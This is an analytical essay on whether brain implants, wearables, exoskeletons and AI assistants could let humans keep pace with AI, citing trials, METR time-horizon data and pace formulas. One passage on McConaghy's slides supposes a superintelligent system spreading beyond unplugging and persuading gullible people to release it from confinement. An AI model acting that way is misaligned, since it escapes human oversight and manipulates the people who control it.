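*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a halt to AI research. It argues that screens already carry information from the internet into the brain, and that the visual system is good at absorbing words. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect new material with the person's existing thoughts, beliefs and skills in the right way. Scientists are still far from knowing the "data format" in which a brain holds any of these. The supplement adds that keyboards,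 mice and steering wheels are hard to beat for output.

The figures support the part of the argument about input. The optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits per second, and a reader uses perhaps 45 of them. A faster connection to the visual cortex would only add to a supply that is already over two million times what the reader uses. To help, a connection would have to deliver information past the bottleneck, which would require knowing the format the brain uses there, and that format is unknown.

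The argument is weaker as a forecast, because researchers could still learn the format. Angle thinks they may find areas between the senses and the decision-making parts of the brain where a modest amount of data would produce a rich experience. The comparison favours screens for now, but it would need to be revisited if they do. Input to the brain also matters more than output for a supervisor, who can refuse with one click but first has to read what the agent has done.

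### Interfaces that need no surgery

Few healthy people want an operation on their brain. Will Biederman, who designed the chip in Neuralink's first implants, says only around a hundred people have received implanted interfaces. Any plan that depends on many people keeping up with AI therefore needs a device they can put on and take off, and several companies are trying to build one.

The best funded is Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded. In January 2026 it raised $252 million in its seed round, a start-up's first large round of investment. OpenAI was among the investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. The company wants to use ultrasound instead of electrodes to reach more neurons with less damage. OpenAI describes the approach as a combination of biology, devices and AI. The biological part could be a molecular reporter, a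 molecule placed in nerve cells so that they reflect sound differently when active. Even without electrodes, someone would still have to get these molecules into the brain. The announcement does not give an information rate.

Ultrasound can also measure brain activity without added molecules. Active regions draw more blood, and a scanner can detect the change in flow. The method covers a wide area, but blood flow takes a second or more to respond, while a neuron's spike lasts a thousandth of a second. This delay makes fast control of a cursor difficult, though an interface could still be useful because people hold some intentions for several seconds. The skull is another obstacle because it weakens and distorts the sound.

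Bridge Neurotech, Biederman's new company, wants to put such a scanner into a wearable device and have AI models decode the signal. It announced $13.5 million in funding in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reports that the company's first human study was still enrolling healthy adults and people with a synthetic plate in place of part of the skull. Biederman previously led work at Forest Neurotech on the first miniature device of this type for imaging the human brain. Such devices can already image brain activity, but using one to send messages through an intact skull is still only a plan.

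Conduit, a start-up that trains models on recordings from outside the head, promises the most. Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI to join it in July 2026. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) describes a morning in 2027 when she wears a headband, looks at a chart and feels confused by the labels, and a model turns that feeling into a written instruction for an AI agent. In her scenario, the agent receives her encoded thoughts directly by 2030, and by 2035 the system also writes to the brain and the AI feels like another limb. She calls these scenes optimistic but highly plausible.

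The result she gives in support is much narrower. Conduit's model converts brain activity into a vector that represents meaning, and the team measures how closely its direction matches that of the vector for what the person actually wrote. Each tenfold increase in the hours of data, such as from 1,000 to 10,000, raises this similarity by the same amount. The trend is a reason to collect more data, but similarity of meaning is not a word error rate. A model could score well after decoding "delete the last paragraph" as "rewrite the last paragraph", because the two are close in meaning.

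Bashkansky replies that decoding need not be perfect. A satellite signal in a city is too noisy to locate a car by itself, but it works well when combined with a map and a route. A language model with enough context could likewise compensate for noise in decoded thoughts. That is plausible, but it changes what the device measures. In her example, a vague annoyance at a chart becomes three precise requests. Most of the words come from the model's knowledge of what people in her position usually want, and perhaps only a few bits of information come from her. She also imagines switching on automatic sending, so that each request reaches the agent before she has seen it. This removes the confirmation step that, for Jiang, turns a decoded brain state into something a person has said.

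## How to measure what augmentation adds to a person's ability

A low information rate doesn't rule out augmentation, because a few well-chosen bits can be worth a lot. The test is whether people do better with a device than without it. "Without it" should mean that they lose the device but keep every ordinary tool they would have had anyway:

gain from augmentation = (person + best ordinary tools + device) − (person + best ordinary tools)

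In late 2026, the best ordinary tools for mental work include an AI assistant on a screen. If researchers left the assistant out of the second bracket, almost any implant would look impressive. Suppose a woman uses an implant to ask an AI system for a market analysis and gets a better one than she could have written alone. Her colleague types the same request and gets the same analysis. The assistant produced the improvement, and the implant saved her a few seconds of typing at most. An essay in The Conversation imagines a brain link that answers a calculation as soon as the user thinks of it. This would be superhuman compared with pencil and paper, but compared with a phone it would save only the time needed to take the phone out.

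Most implant trials compare patients with their own condition before the operation, which measures restoration. The size of the gain then depends on how much the patient had lost, just as glasses greatly help a short-sighted person but don't help someone who already sees well.

*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) uses a broader definition of human enhancement, which covers any technology that improves functioning beyond the normal or provides a capability that normal people lack. It suggests that a paralysed person who controls a computer by thought arguably qualifies, since nobody can do that without a device. For AI risk, however, how much people can get done is what matters, so this otherwise reasonable definition is the wrong test.

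### Exoskeletons

The best measurements of augmentation come from exoskeletons, because researchers can test them on healthy people. Participants walk in the exoskeleton while wearing a mask that records their oxygen use, which shows how much energy they use. Researchers compare this with the energy they use when the exoskeleton's motors are off, or when they walk in ordinary shoes.

*Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (Yuan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a hip exoskeleton weighing almost 6 kg on eight healthy adults. Participants used 19.7 per cent less energy with the motors on than with the motors off, but wearing the unpowered device raised their energy use by 13.1 per cent compared with walking without it. If a person uses 100 units of energy walking without the device, they use about 113 with it unpowered and about 91 with the motors on.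 The device therefore saves a healthy walker about 9 per cent, less than half of the 19.7 per cent saving. Of these figures, the paper's abstract gives only the 19.7 per cent.

Other devices show a similar gap. The table also includes a knee exoskeleton from *A Single-Source Dual-Drive Flexible Knee Assistive Exoskeleton for Elderly Daily Locomotion* and a device from *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy for older adults*.

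| Device | Participants | Energy saved against the unpowered device | Energy saved against no device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip exoskeleton | 8 healthy adults | 19.7% | 9.1% |
| Knee exoskeleton, level ground | 6 people | 10.0% | 4.3% |
| Exoskeleton for older adults | older adults | 19.2% | 12.7%, not statistically significant |

Averages also hide large differences between people. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control (MARL-Exo) for Metabolic Energy Reduction* (2026) reports a test of another hip device on another eight participants. Six of them used less energy with the device, two of them by more than 20 per cent, and the other two saved none. The average saving was 7.4 per cent, but with so few people and so much variation it was not statistically significant. Two measurements of the same person walking without the device in one session differed by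 about 7 per cent on average, so a single measurement could easily show a gain or a loss that isn't there.

*Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world* (Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) reports a stronger result, measured on a public pavement. Ten people wore a motorised ankle exoskeleton that adjusted its timing and force to each wearer during an hour of ordinary walking. Compared with walking in normal shoes, they chose to walk 9 per cent faster and used 17 per cent less energy over the same distance, a saving equivalent to taking off a 9.2 kg backpack. Generic settings gave only about half the benefit. The exoskeleton passes the strict test of augmentation for walking, for as long as the battery lasts, which is at least half an hour.

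Results with heavy loads are harder to interpret. Bryan, Franks and colleagues (2021), in *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking with worn loads*, reduced the energy people used to walk with a load of 30 per cent of their body weight. The saving was 43 per cent compared with wearing the device unpowered. The three participants each had more than 70 hours of practice, and they did not carry the motors, which stood beside the treadmill. The best earlier devices for loaded walking had saved at most 15 per cent, but that was compared with wearing no device.

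Another approach is to let a frame carry the load. *A Rigid-Flexible Coupled Lower Limb Exoskeleton for Enhancing Load-Bearing Ambulation* cites an exoskeleton without motors that transfers 88 per cent of a 30 kg load to the ground while its wearer stands still. The share falls to an average of 42 per cent during walking, when a soldier or porter would need the support most.

Saving energy doesn't always let people do more. In *The impact of a commercial lower extremity exoskeleton on metabolic load* (Sefton, Neal and colleagues, 2025), nine healthy adults carried a rucksack on an increasingly steep treadmill in a warm room until they were exhausted or 40 minutes had passed. An ankle exoskeleton cut their energy use per minute by 9.8 per cent, yet the individual times in the paper average 24 minutes with the device and 25 without. Five people lasted longer with it, but two stopped far sooner.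 One had foot pain, and the other kept tripping because her device was too big. She said she could have completed both trials much more easily in her own army boots, which are the best ordinary tool for this job.

### Extra thumbs and arms

An exoskeleton strengthens movements that people already make, whereas a robotic thumb or arm adds new movements. *Human movement augmentation* (2021) describes it as an open question whether people can control an additional limb without limiting their natural movements. In one encouraging precedent, people born with an extra finger on each hand can control all their fingers, handle objects better than others and show no apparent loss elsewhere. But they grew up with those fingers, while a buyer of a robotic finger has to learn to use it as an adult.

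The designer Dani Clode's Third Thumb is a 3D-printed robotic thumb worn on the side of the palm opposite the natural one. The wearer presses down with the right big toe to pull it across the hand and with the left to pull it up towards the fingers. Clode, Dowdall and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device across a large and diverse sample*, tested it on 596 visitors to a science exhibition, aged 3 to 96. Of these, 98 per cent moved objects with it within the first minute of use. One task was to pick up pegs using only the robotic thumb. This is a sensible test of whether people can operate the device, but most of them would surely have picked up the pegs faster with their own fingers.

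Longer training with the thumb may have a drawback. In an experiment led by Paulina Kieliba at University College London, 20 people wore it for six hours a day over five days, according to ScienceAlert. They learned to use it without much thought and felt it was part of their body, but they also changed the way they moved their natural fingers. Brain scans showed that the hand was represented less distinctly in the brain area that controls movement and touch. New Atlas reports that this had returned to normal a week later. Kieliba pointed out that the hand's representation stays stable even after an arm is amputated, which makes a change after five days remarkable. Nobody knows whether the change would fade as quickly after years of use.

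Some people can also learn more demanding tasks. In *Playing the piano with a robotic 3rd thumb* (2021), a pianist learned to play with eleven fingers within an hour. *Human motor augmentation with an extra robotic arm without functional interference* (Dominijanni, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2023) used virtual reality to train people to control a third arm. Newcomers succeeded in 74 per cent of attempts on average, and experienced users had a success rate 22.2 per cent higher. A single-session trial will therefore underestimate what such a device can do.

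Even a large gain in strength or dexterity would do little against a software rival, because being able to walk farther doesn't help people stop an AI system from breaking into computers or manipulating markets. If the system needs physical work done, it can direct robots, and a robot that carries 30 kg doesn't have to carry a person as well. Advances in exoskeletons may also help robots. Yuan and colleagues' controller is a small neural network trained in simulation alongside a second network that moved a virtual body with 26 muscles. Engineers can use the same kind of training to teach a robot to walk.

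Physical augmentation might still be useful as a reserve. If people stopped trusting their automated systems, they would have to repair power lines, move supplies and shut down data centres by hand. The ankle exoskeleton that Slade and colleagues built runs on its own small computer, so it needs no outside AI service. But forklifts and extra workers are also available, and any exoskeleton would have to improve on them.

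### Memory implants

Among implants meant to improve thinking, the memory prosthesis has the most direct evidence. It works on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms new memories. Cells in one region, called CA3, send signals to cells in another, called CA1, which pass them on to the rest of the brain. Electrodes record both regions while a patient memorises things, and a computer model learns to predict the pattern in CA1 from the pattern in CA3. The device can then deliver the predicted pattern to CA1 as electrical pulses when the patient's own cells might fail to produce it.

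Researchers usually test memory prostheses with a task called delayed match-to-sample. The patient sees an image, waits, and then picks it out from several others. According to the review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks for next-generation hippocampal memory prosthetics*, the first human trial involved eight patients with epilepsy or traumatic brain injury and improved their performance by about 35 per cent. The review adds that nobody has established whether the effect extends to larger groups and other tasks. Pulses that follow a fixed rhythm, without a model of the patient's own brain activity, often make memory worse.

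A gain of 35 per cent can be large for a patient and still fall short of augmentation. If a patient picks the right image 50 times out of 100 without stimulation, that gain would raise the score to about 68, which a healthy person might reach unaided. Anyone allowed to photograph the first image with a phone could score 100. A memory implant would have to help with something a phone can't do, and the matching task doesn't test for this. One example is bringing the right memory to mind when the user doesn't know that it is relevant.

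Later trials have produced mixed results. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2024) used fixed stimulation patterns, each derived from the patient's own brain activity for a particular category of image. Performance changed significantly in 22.4 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, with roughly 15 per cent improving and 8 per cent getting worse. Patients with a damaged memory may reasonably accept those odds, but a healthy person has more to lose.

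*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients With a History of Head Impact and/or Brain Injury* (2022) says that the model behind these memory devices can "restore and even enhance" memory processing in rodents, monkeys and people, but the people were patients rather than healthy volunteers. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a review, calls current memory devices "still largely exploratory" because scientists don't fully understand how human memory works.

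As of late 2026, no published trial is known to have shown that an implant improves a healthy person's reasoning. This is partly because surgeons have good reasons not to operate on healthy brains, so the lack of a positive result is weak evidence that such an implant is impossible. But anyone who predicts one is extrapolating from cursor control and image-matching tasks to a kind of ability that nobody has tested.

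### Stimulation and headbands for healthy people

Researchers can test stimulation from outside the skull on healthy volunteers much more easily than brain implants. The best-known method, transcranial direct current stimulation, passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. Erler and Müller report a good safety record in healthy people, with some uncertainty about long-term and heavier use. The evidence that it works is weaker, because small studies have reported better memory or attention in healthy adults but other researchers have often failed to reproduce such gains.

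Expectations may explain some of the positive results, since people who believe a current is improving their thinking may try harder. A good trial therefore gives half the participants sham stimulation, in which the device looks and feels the same but delivers almost no current.

Headbands that only record brain activity need a similar control. BrainCo, which makes a headband for measuring attention, has claimed that the data teachers get from it can help design games that train students to concentrate. Some Chinese schools tried the headband. Researchers have questioned the company's claim and the reliability of such measurements. Erler and Müller point out that an inaccurate headband might improve attention anyway, because students know that someone is monitoring them. Researchers could check this by giving some students a headband that records nothing.

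### AI assistants as augmentation

Some people would say that AI assistants are already a successful form of augmentation. Vinge's broad definition of intelligence amplification would certainly include them. An assistant requires no surgery, costs little, and improves whenever its maker releases a better model, while an implant stays in the skull for years. If the aim is to get more intellectual work done, it hardly matters whether the technology is inside or outside the skull.

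The usual objection is that a tool doesn't change its user. Erler and Müller give the example of a calculator, which produces the right answer to a multiplication by doing it for the user, whose mathematical ability stays the same. They use "intellectual augmentation" broadly, for technology that improves mental performance or decisions, whether or not it changes how the person functions.

The distinction matters when someone has to supervise AI. In an emergency involving misaligned AI, assistants might be unavailable or untrustworthy, and a supervisor would then keep only the improvement in their own ability to find errors.

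Philosophers who defend the "extended mind" thesis argue that a tool can become part of its user's mind. Andy Clark, one of the thesis's originators, says the tool must be reliably available and regularly used, its information must be easy to access, and the user must accept that information more or less automatically. A smartphone assistant could meet all of these conditions. But the more fully an AI assistant meets them, the less its user checks what it says, which makes the user worse at supervising it.

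People who hand their thinking to a machine may also lose the ability to do it themselves, a worry Erler and Müller discuss as mental atrophy. They reply that some skills aren't worth keeping. A man with no interest in investing, for example, can leave his retirement savings to a human or artificial adviser and spend his time on something else. They are more concerned about moral reasoning, because a person who can only repeat a device's reasons for a serious decision has failed to develop an important part of themselves. An assistant could avoid this problem by asking questions that make users work out their own answers, and users can also examine its advice before accepting it.

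These arguments concern what could happen, and Erler and Müller give no measurements of skill gained or lost. The effect probably depends on how people use the tool. A student who asks an assistant to criticise an essay may learn to write better, and one who asks it to write the essay probably won't. To find out, researchers would need to test people without the assistant before and after several months of use, and compare them with people who did the same work unaided. A trial that measured only what people produce with the assistant could show a large gain even if their unaided skill was declining.

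### What a convincing trial would require

A trial of real augmentation needs a fair comparison, tasks that matter for AI risk, and enough time for the effects of practice and loss of skill to show.

| Part of the trial | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Participants | Healthy adults for a wearable device. For an implant, people who already have one for medical reasons and whose reasoning is unimpaired, such as Arbaugh. |
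| Comparison | The same people work with the device on and off, in random order, with the same AI assistant both times. If possible, neither they nor the people marking their work know which setting is active. |
| Control group | Healthy people with similar education who use a keyboard, a screen and the same assistant, and spend as much time practising. |
| Tasks | Unfamiliar problems with answers that experts can check, such as finding errors planted in an AI agent's work or designing an experiment. |
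| Duration | At least six months of regular use, with tests of unaided skill at the start, at the end and a month after use stops. |
| Harms | Surgical complications, device failures, pain, changes in sleep or mood, and loss of unaided skill. The results list everyone who got worse or dropped out. |

An implant study needs a control group, since a paralysed participant may do much better with the implant on than off simply because it replaces a mouse.

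The number of participants depends on the size of the expected gain and on how much it varies from person to person. For the comparison between on and off, a standard approximation is:

participants needed ≈ 7.85 × (standard deviation of individual gains / average gain)²

The standard deviation measures how much people's gains vary around the average. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The hip exoskeleton trial with an average saving of 7.4 per cent had a standard deviation of 10 per cent, so it would have needed at least 15 participants, but it had eight. A trial of an implant that improved reasoning by half a standard deviation would need about 32 people, more than the 21 participants Neuralink had in January 2026.

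## How to compare the pace of augmentation with the pace of AI

A trial of the kind just described would take at least six months, and AI systems would improve in that time, so even a large gain could be out of date by publication. How long a gain keeps a person ahead of AI depends on its size and on how fast AI improves, and can be estimated with a short calculation.

### How long a fixed advantage lasts

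Suppose a person is level with the best AI system, and a device then makes that person k times as able. If AI ability doubles every d months and the device never improves, the lead lasts:

time ahead = d × log2(k) months

AI needs log₂(k) doublings to close a k-fold lead, which is one doubling for a twofold lead and about 3.3 for a tenfold lead.

| AI ability doubles every | A twofold lead lasts | A tenfold lead lasts | A hundredfold lead lasts |
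|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 23 months | 47 months |

Increasing a lead from tenfold to a hundredfold adds only as much time as the first tenfold did, although the device is presumably far harder to build. Neuralink's record for cursor control is about 13 per cent better than its engineers' score with a mouse. Nobody claims that an implant raises a person's whole ability by that much, but even if one did, the lead would last only about three weeks if AI doubled every four months.

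The formula favors the device because it assumes that the person and AI start out equally able. If AI is already five times as able as the person, a tenfold gain leaves only a twofold lead. Development time also reduces the lead. While engineers spend T months building and testing a device, AI's ability grows by a factor of 2^(T/d), where d is its doubling time in months. If the device provides a smaller gain than that, its first users will already be behind AI when they receive it.

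The formula is also unfair to the device in one way, because engineers may go on improving it. If the user's ability doubles every m months after the first gain, the lead lasts longer:

time ahead = log2(k) / (1/d − 1/m) months

If AI doubles every four months and the user every twelve, a twofold lead lasts six months instead of four, and a tenfold lead lasts 20 instead of 13. If the user doubles as fast as AI does, the lead never runs out. So a one-off gain of any realistic size keeps the user ahead for months or a few years, and anyone who hopes for more has to explain how people could keep improving at roughly the rate of software.

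### METR's estimate of the doubling time

The best-known evidence on d comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new models, explains the method. METR pays experienced professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one in two.

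*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the doubling time for 2024 may be as short as four months. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which is the three-month row of the table. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

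The pace calculation needs the doubling time, not the horizons, and the doubling time seems to be more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the times recorded for humans, some of which rest on very few attempts. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between professionals would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the people who tried and failed would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, but this possible bias remains untested.

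The larger problem is that task length is an imperfect measure of ability, because tasks do not get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared task length with difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from three-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. This means the growth of ability can speed up or slow down while the doubling time stays the same.

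METR also lists several limits of its measurements. Its tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a person who already knows the code would often be quicker. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 50 per cent success rate is also far too low for many purposes, such as running a company's payroll.

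Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), thinks these limits have badly misled forecasters. Naam uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If that holds for other kinds of work, d is longer than seven months for real work, and an augmented person would have more time than the table gives.

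Evidence from Anthropic suggests faster growth. METR studied the company's internal research for 11 weeks and reported on 5 November that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the acceleration to researchers at Anthropic using AI as an assistant. This is compatible with Naam's figures, because a model may improve quickly on tests but more slowly at messy work. Naam's figures are a better guide to what AI does in an office today, while METR's are more useful for judging whether the doubling time will stay constant, and they suggest it may be getting shorter.

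Nobody has put an augmented person on the same scale, and it is not obvious how to. Someone who works twice as fast finishes a two-hour task in one hour, but may still fail at a task that needs a better idea. People also start behind on speed, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans at the tasks the agents complete. The table is a rough guide to how quickly a gain loses its value, but it can't be used to predict when a particular person will fall behind.

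### The implant cycle, with Neuralink as the example

A new implant goes through a fixed series of stages. Engineers test it in animals, and a regulator decides whether to allow a first study in people. The company recruits participants, surgeons operate, and researchers follow the participants for months or years to find faults. Engineers then redesign the device, and some changes need new animal tests or new permission. The company then runs a pivotal trial, which is meant to supply the main evidence of safety and benefit, and applies to sell the product.

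Neuralink, founded in 2016, opened recruitment for its first human trial on 19 September 2023, according to Tesla Mag. It operated on Arbaugh in January 2024 and on two more people that year. Fortune's *Musk says Neuralink implanted third patient with brain device* (2025) reports that Musk planned 20 to 30 more operations in 2025. Neuralink had 21 participants in late January 2026, so it performed at most 18 of these operations, slightly fewer than the low end of his plan. Seven took place at one London hospital between October and December, according to UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, so the pace was rising.

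In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin LINK, its first pivotal trial, for people with paralysis. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have now received the implant. Neuralink has not announced how many people the trial will include or when it will finish, and success would not automatically allow the company to sell the device. Although Neuralink is well funded, it took ten years from its founding to begin a pivotal trial of a device meant to restore lost function. An implant for healthy people would probably take longer, because a regulator would weigh the risk of brain surgery against a much smaller benefit.

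Thirty-four months passed between the first human operation and permission for the pivotal trial. In that time AI ability would have grown about 29-fold if it doubled every seven months, and about 360-fold if it doubled every four. An implant designed in January 2024 to keep its user level with AI would have needed that much spare ability from the start. The same contrast appears in METR's log, which shows that new models were added to its chart 15 times between March 2025 and May 2026.

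Some parts of the cycle are quick. Neuralink changed its surgical procedure between its first and second patients, both in 2024. Decoders improve even faster because engineers can replace them without an operation. Only the hardware, the surgery and the follow-up take as long as medical development usually does.

The pace of augmentation depends on how many people receive implants as well as when the technology is ready. After Neuralink announced a move to high-volume production, The Debrief asked the company's competitors what that could mean. Carolina Aguilar, who runs the implant company INBRAIN Neuroelectronics, expects hundreds of implants a year, moving towards the low thousands, and possibly tens of thousands eventually. Florian Solzbacher of Blackrock Neurotech says that problems with scaling usually arise in every area at once. By contrast, an AI company can run as many copies of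 a model as its computers can support on the day training finishes.

### Birds, horses and the limits of the skull

Yudkowsky's comparison of the Boeing 747 with an enlarged bird explains the difference in pace, although it is usually taken as a claim about whether flight or birds are easier to understand. An engineer who enlarges a bird has to keep it alive and healthy at every step, while one who builds an aeroplane can test a wing until it breaks. AI developers can likewise discard a failed training run and start another. Most stages of the implant cycle exist because patients may not be treated as expendable.

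The online supplement *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* answers "No" and compares the idea to engineers in 1908 trying to build a cyborg horse that can keep up with the Model T, Ford's mass-market car. Such a horse is possible in principle, but it would not arrive before the car or at about the same time, even if the engineers had begun two to twenty years earlier. The supplement argues that, similarly, technology will be good enough to build a superintelligence long before it is good enough to make a human brain match one.

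Sotala and Yampolskiy cite figures from Clark, who reports that Britain's working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and numbered fewer than two million by 1924. The horses were as strong as ever, but once engines could do the same work, the wage at which anyone would employ a horse no longer paid for its feed. Augmented workers' wages could likewise fall below their living costs, even if they remained as good at the job as before.

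Both analogies are persuasive about competition, because a horse and a car do the same work and the buyer picks the better one. They are less persuasive about jobs such as safety research, where a person does not have to outperform an AI system to be useful. The supplement itself says that humanity should be augmenting people, because smarter humans might help find a way out of the danger. The horse analogy also assumes that nothing limits how much the car improves, but a law or treaty could restrict AI development.

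Physical limits support the same conclusion as the analogies. The skull has limited room for extra hardware. Every calculation on an implanted chip gives off heat, and brain tissue tolerates only a small rise in temperature, so designers send heavy computing to machines outside the head. Neurons also limit speed, since a transistor in an ordinary processor can switch millions of times during a single neural spike.

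Bostrom's objections, as Sotala and Yampolskiy report them, concern what people might lose by keeping up with AI. He worries about handing skills to non-conscious modules. He also points out that people enjoy humour, love, literature and parenthood because such tastes were useful to their ancestors, and that these tastes could gradually die out if competition favoured minds without them. People might then keep pace with AI only by giving up much of what they hoped to protect.

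### Tools that improve along with AI

An augmented person's abilities can improve as AI improves. Chip.pl describes a test in which a Neuralink participant gives orders to a Grok agent. Whenever xAI releases a better agent, he will have it without further surgery, so for that part of his ability, the doubling time m equals d.

But the part that improves is the AI agent, which anyone with a keyboard can also use. This improvement gives him no lead over the AI system, because the system improves by exactly as much as his tool does. His own contribution, such as deciding what he wants and checking the result, does not speed up, so it takes up a growing share of the total time as the agent gets faster.

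This kind of augmentation is already strong among Anthropic's researchers. In informal polls and interviews, those who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These self-estimates are probably too high, but no implant has produced a comparable gain. Because these researchers are building the next AI model, their higher productivity also shortens the doubling time that augmented people would have to beat.

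AI could also speed up neurotechnology. Neuralink already uses machine learning on past recordings to improve its decoders, and The News International reports that the company wants a system that learns continually from all its users. Better AI might also remove obstacles by helping engineers choose electrode materials, plan operations or work out how the brain encodes meaning.

How much this helps depends on which stage takes the most time. If AI cut the time needed to design an implant from two years to two weeks, a safety study that follows patients for a year would still take a year. A footnote in the supplement describes another problem. If scientists began to work out the brain's data format, AI researchers might use a half-understood version of it before the biologists could finish, and neuroscience would then have helped AI before it helped augmentation.

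### Add-on designs

*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) distinguishes replacing parts of the brain with something better from adding capacity to a brain that stays as it is. Kitamura considers add-ons the more promising way to counter AI because they can grow beyond the size of the skull, which limits replacements.

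Kitamura compares three kinds of add-on: an interface to external computers, a brain organoid (brain tissue grown from stem cells), and a hybrid of the two. In the model, a natural brain has a fixed capacity, each add-on increases that capacity, and AI ability grows exponentially. People need no augmentation until AI reaches the capacity of a natural brain. An interface is enough for a while after that, but later only organoids or hybrids are enough.

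The interface reaches a limit because Kitamura assumes that the thinking that makes a person's consent valid must happen in that person's own brain. The model lets external computers grow indefinitely, but the brain has to take in enough of their work to agree or refuse, and its capacity is limited. Beyond that capacity, the machine's decisions are no longer the user's. Organoid tissue raises the limit because the model counts it as part of the brain, but it also carries a risk to the user's identity, which grows with the size of the organoid. The hybrid needs less tissue for the same total capacity, so it carries less of that risk.

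The argument about consent is the valuable part, and it agrees with the measurements of how little information people act on. The claim that organoids can keep up is much weaker, because Kitamura assumes enough engineering and resources without showing where they would come from. The extra tissue would also have to grow exponentially. If AI doubled every seven months, then five years after matching a natural brain it would have about 380 times the brain's capacity. Someone who relied on organoids alone would need 379 extra brains' worth of tissue, or about half a tonne, if capacity rose in proportion to weight. If AI doubled every four months, they would need more than 32,000 brains' worth.

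Kitamura acknowledges that the model leaves out how fast augmentation technology develops, and that nobody yet knows how to integrate organoids and interfaces into a human brain. The model therefore shows only that an add-on has no ceiling in principle, which does not answer the objection in the horse analogy that nobody could build one in time.

### From consumer demand to uploading

Trent McConaghy, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thinks demand will make augmentation advance fast enough to keep up with AI. In his slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he rejects the usual remedies for AI risk. He argues that nobody could unplug a superintelligent system because it could spread to many places, that it could persuade gullible people to release it from stronger confinement, and that plans to slow AI down fail because there are no brakes. The remaining option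 is what he calls a competitive substrate, hardware for human minds that can match the hardware of AI.

His route starts with products people can already buy, such as smart glasses, eye tracking and headphones that read brain signals. Consumers would use them for silent messaging, composing a message by thought or eye movement that someone else reads as a subtitle on their glasses. Later they could search recordings of everything they had seen. A silicon "co-brain" could offer over a hundred times the storage and computing power of a biological one, but the slow link to the brain would limit its use. Users would therefore want faster links, including implants and optogenetics, a technique that makes neurons respond to light. Healthy people would see patients with implants outperforming them and demand the same. Governments would allow this because of AI risk, or smaller countries would allow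 it first.

Demand speeds up technology, and the early products on the list are useful enough to sell without any argument about AI. The argument is weakest in the step from glasses to surgery, because healthy people will envy patients only when an implant does something glasses and a phone can't, and no implant has yet done so. Even the hundredfold gain would keep a user ahead for only 27 months if AI doubled every four months, and the same market forces also fund AI.

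McConaghy does not expect the biological brain to keep up in the end. He expects that as the link gets faster, the silicon part will overtake the biological part and then dwarf it, until the person moves to pure silicon. *The Rise of Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI)*, a podcast interview about his plan, describes someone making that move at 94. He argues that it is "all still you", just as a bicycle becomes part of its rider. But a bicycle does none of the rider's thinking, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the same person remains. His plan is a gradual form of uploading, the option that Sotala and Yampolskiy preferred to implants.

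They preferred uploading because software is easier to work on than a living brain. Researchers could record all the relevant activity in an uploaded brain at any level of detail and change any part of it at once, without surgery. They could try a modification on a copy and go back to the original if it failed, which removes the constraint in the bird analogy. An upload could also move to faster hardware as soon as someone built it.

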